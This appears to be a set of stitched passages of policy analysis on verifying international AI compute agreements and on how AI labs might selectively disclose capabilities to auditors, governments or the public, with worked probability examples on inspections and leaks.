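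Because satellite images can't show what a site is computing, they are better for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a violation. Suppose there are 100 large sites, one of which is breaking the agreement, and remote monitoring flags 80% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag about five innocent sites and 0.8 guilty ones, so any flagged site has about a 14% chance of being the violator. An accusation based on that evidence would usually be wrong, but the monitoring would be very useful if inspectors had the right to visit half a dozen sites.

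A limit on compute also weakens as methods improve, as SB 53's threshold does. Governments would have to lower the limit, and they can't know by how much if labs hide their algorithmic progress. Inspectors might need access to test results or records of training runs, while the methods stay confidential.

Employees can reveal information that satellites can't, because some of them know which models are being trained inside a building. Whistleblower protection could therefore strengthen an international agreement, but only in countries where people can safely use it. A government that relied heavily on staff reports would learn much more about violations in open societies than in closed ones.

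### Options for selective disclosure

A lab can disclose some information without publishing everything:

| Option | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish capability but not method | The public and governments can judge timelines | Rivals get an existence proof and may speed up |
| Disclose to auditors only | Experts can check claims against confidential evidence | The public has to trust the auditors and the terms of their access |
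| Disclose after a delay | Outsiders can eventually check and build on the work | A warning may arrive too late |

Publishing a model's capabilities harms a lab least when it is about to release the model anyway, because customers will soon discover what it can do. If the model will stay inside the company, publishing tells rivals things they might not otherwise learn for months, but the public also has the least information about such models from other sources. A lab could publish broad ranges, like those in the EU form on training data, or report that a model has passed a danger threshold without giving its scores.

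Auditors can examine the causes of a problem, which a lab would rarely publish, but each auditor is another person who knows the secret. If each person has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it in a year (the invented figure used earlier), adding 20 auditors to 30 staff raises the chance of at least one disclosure from 14% to 22%. The lab can reduce this risk by giving each auditor access to only one subject. If it also chooses the auditors, controls what they see and edits what they say, it protects the secret but the audit loses much of its credibility. Letting auditors report refusals, a right Apollo and Transluce both negotiated, restores some of that credibility and requires little of the lab.

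Delayed publication works better for methods than for safety warnings. If an insight's advantage halves every four months, only an eighth of it remains after a year, so publishing then gives away little and lets outsiders check the work. A safety warning delayed by a year may reach other labs after they have trained several models with the same flaw. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but a lab may not be able to fix a flaw that arose in training without retraining the model. The lab can instead announce the danger at once and explain the cause later. METR reported on the Hugging Face incident within weeks, so an outside investigation of a sensitive event doesn't have to take a year.
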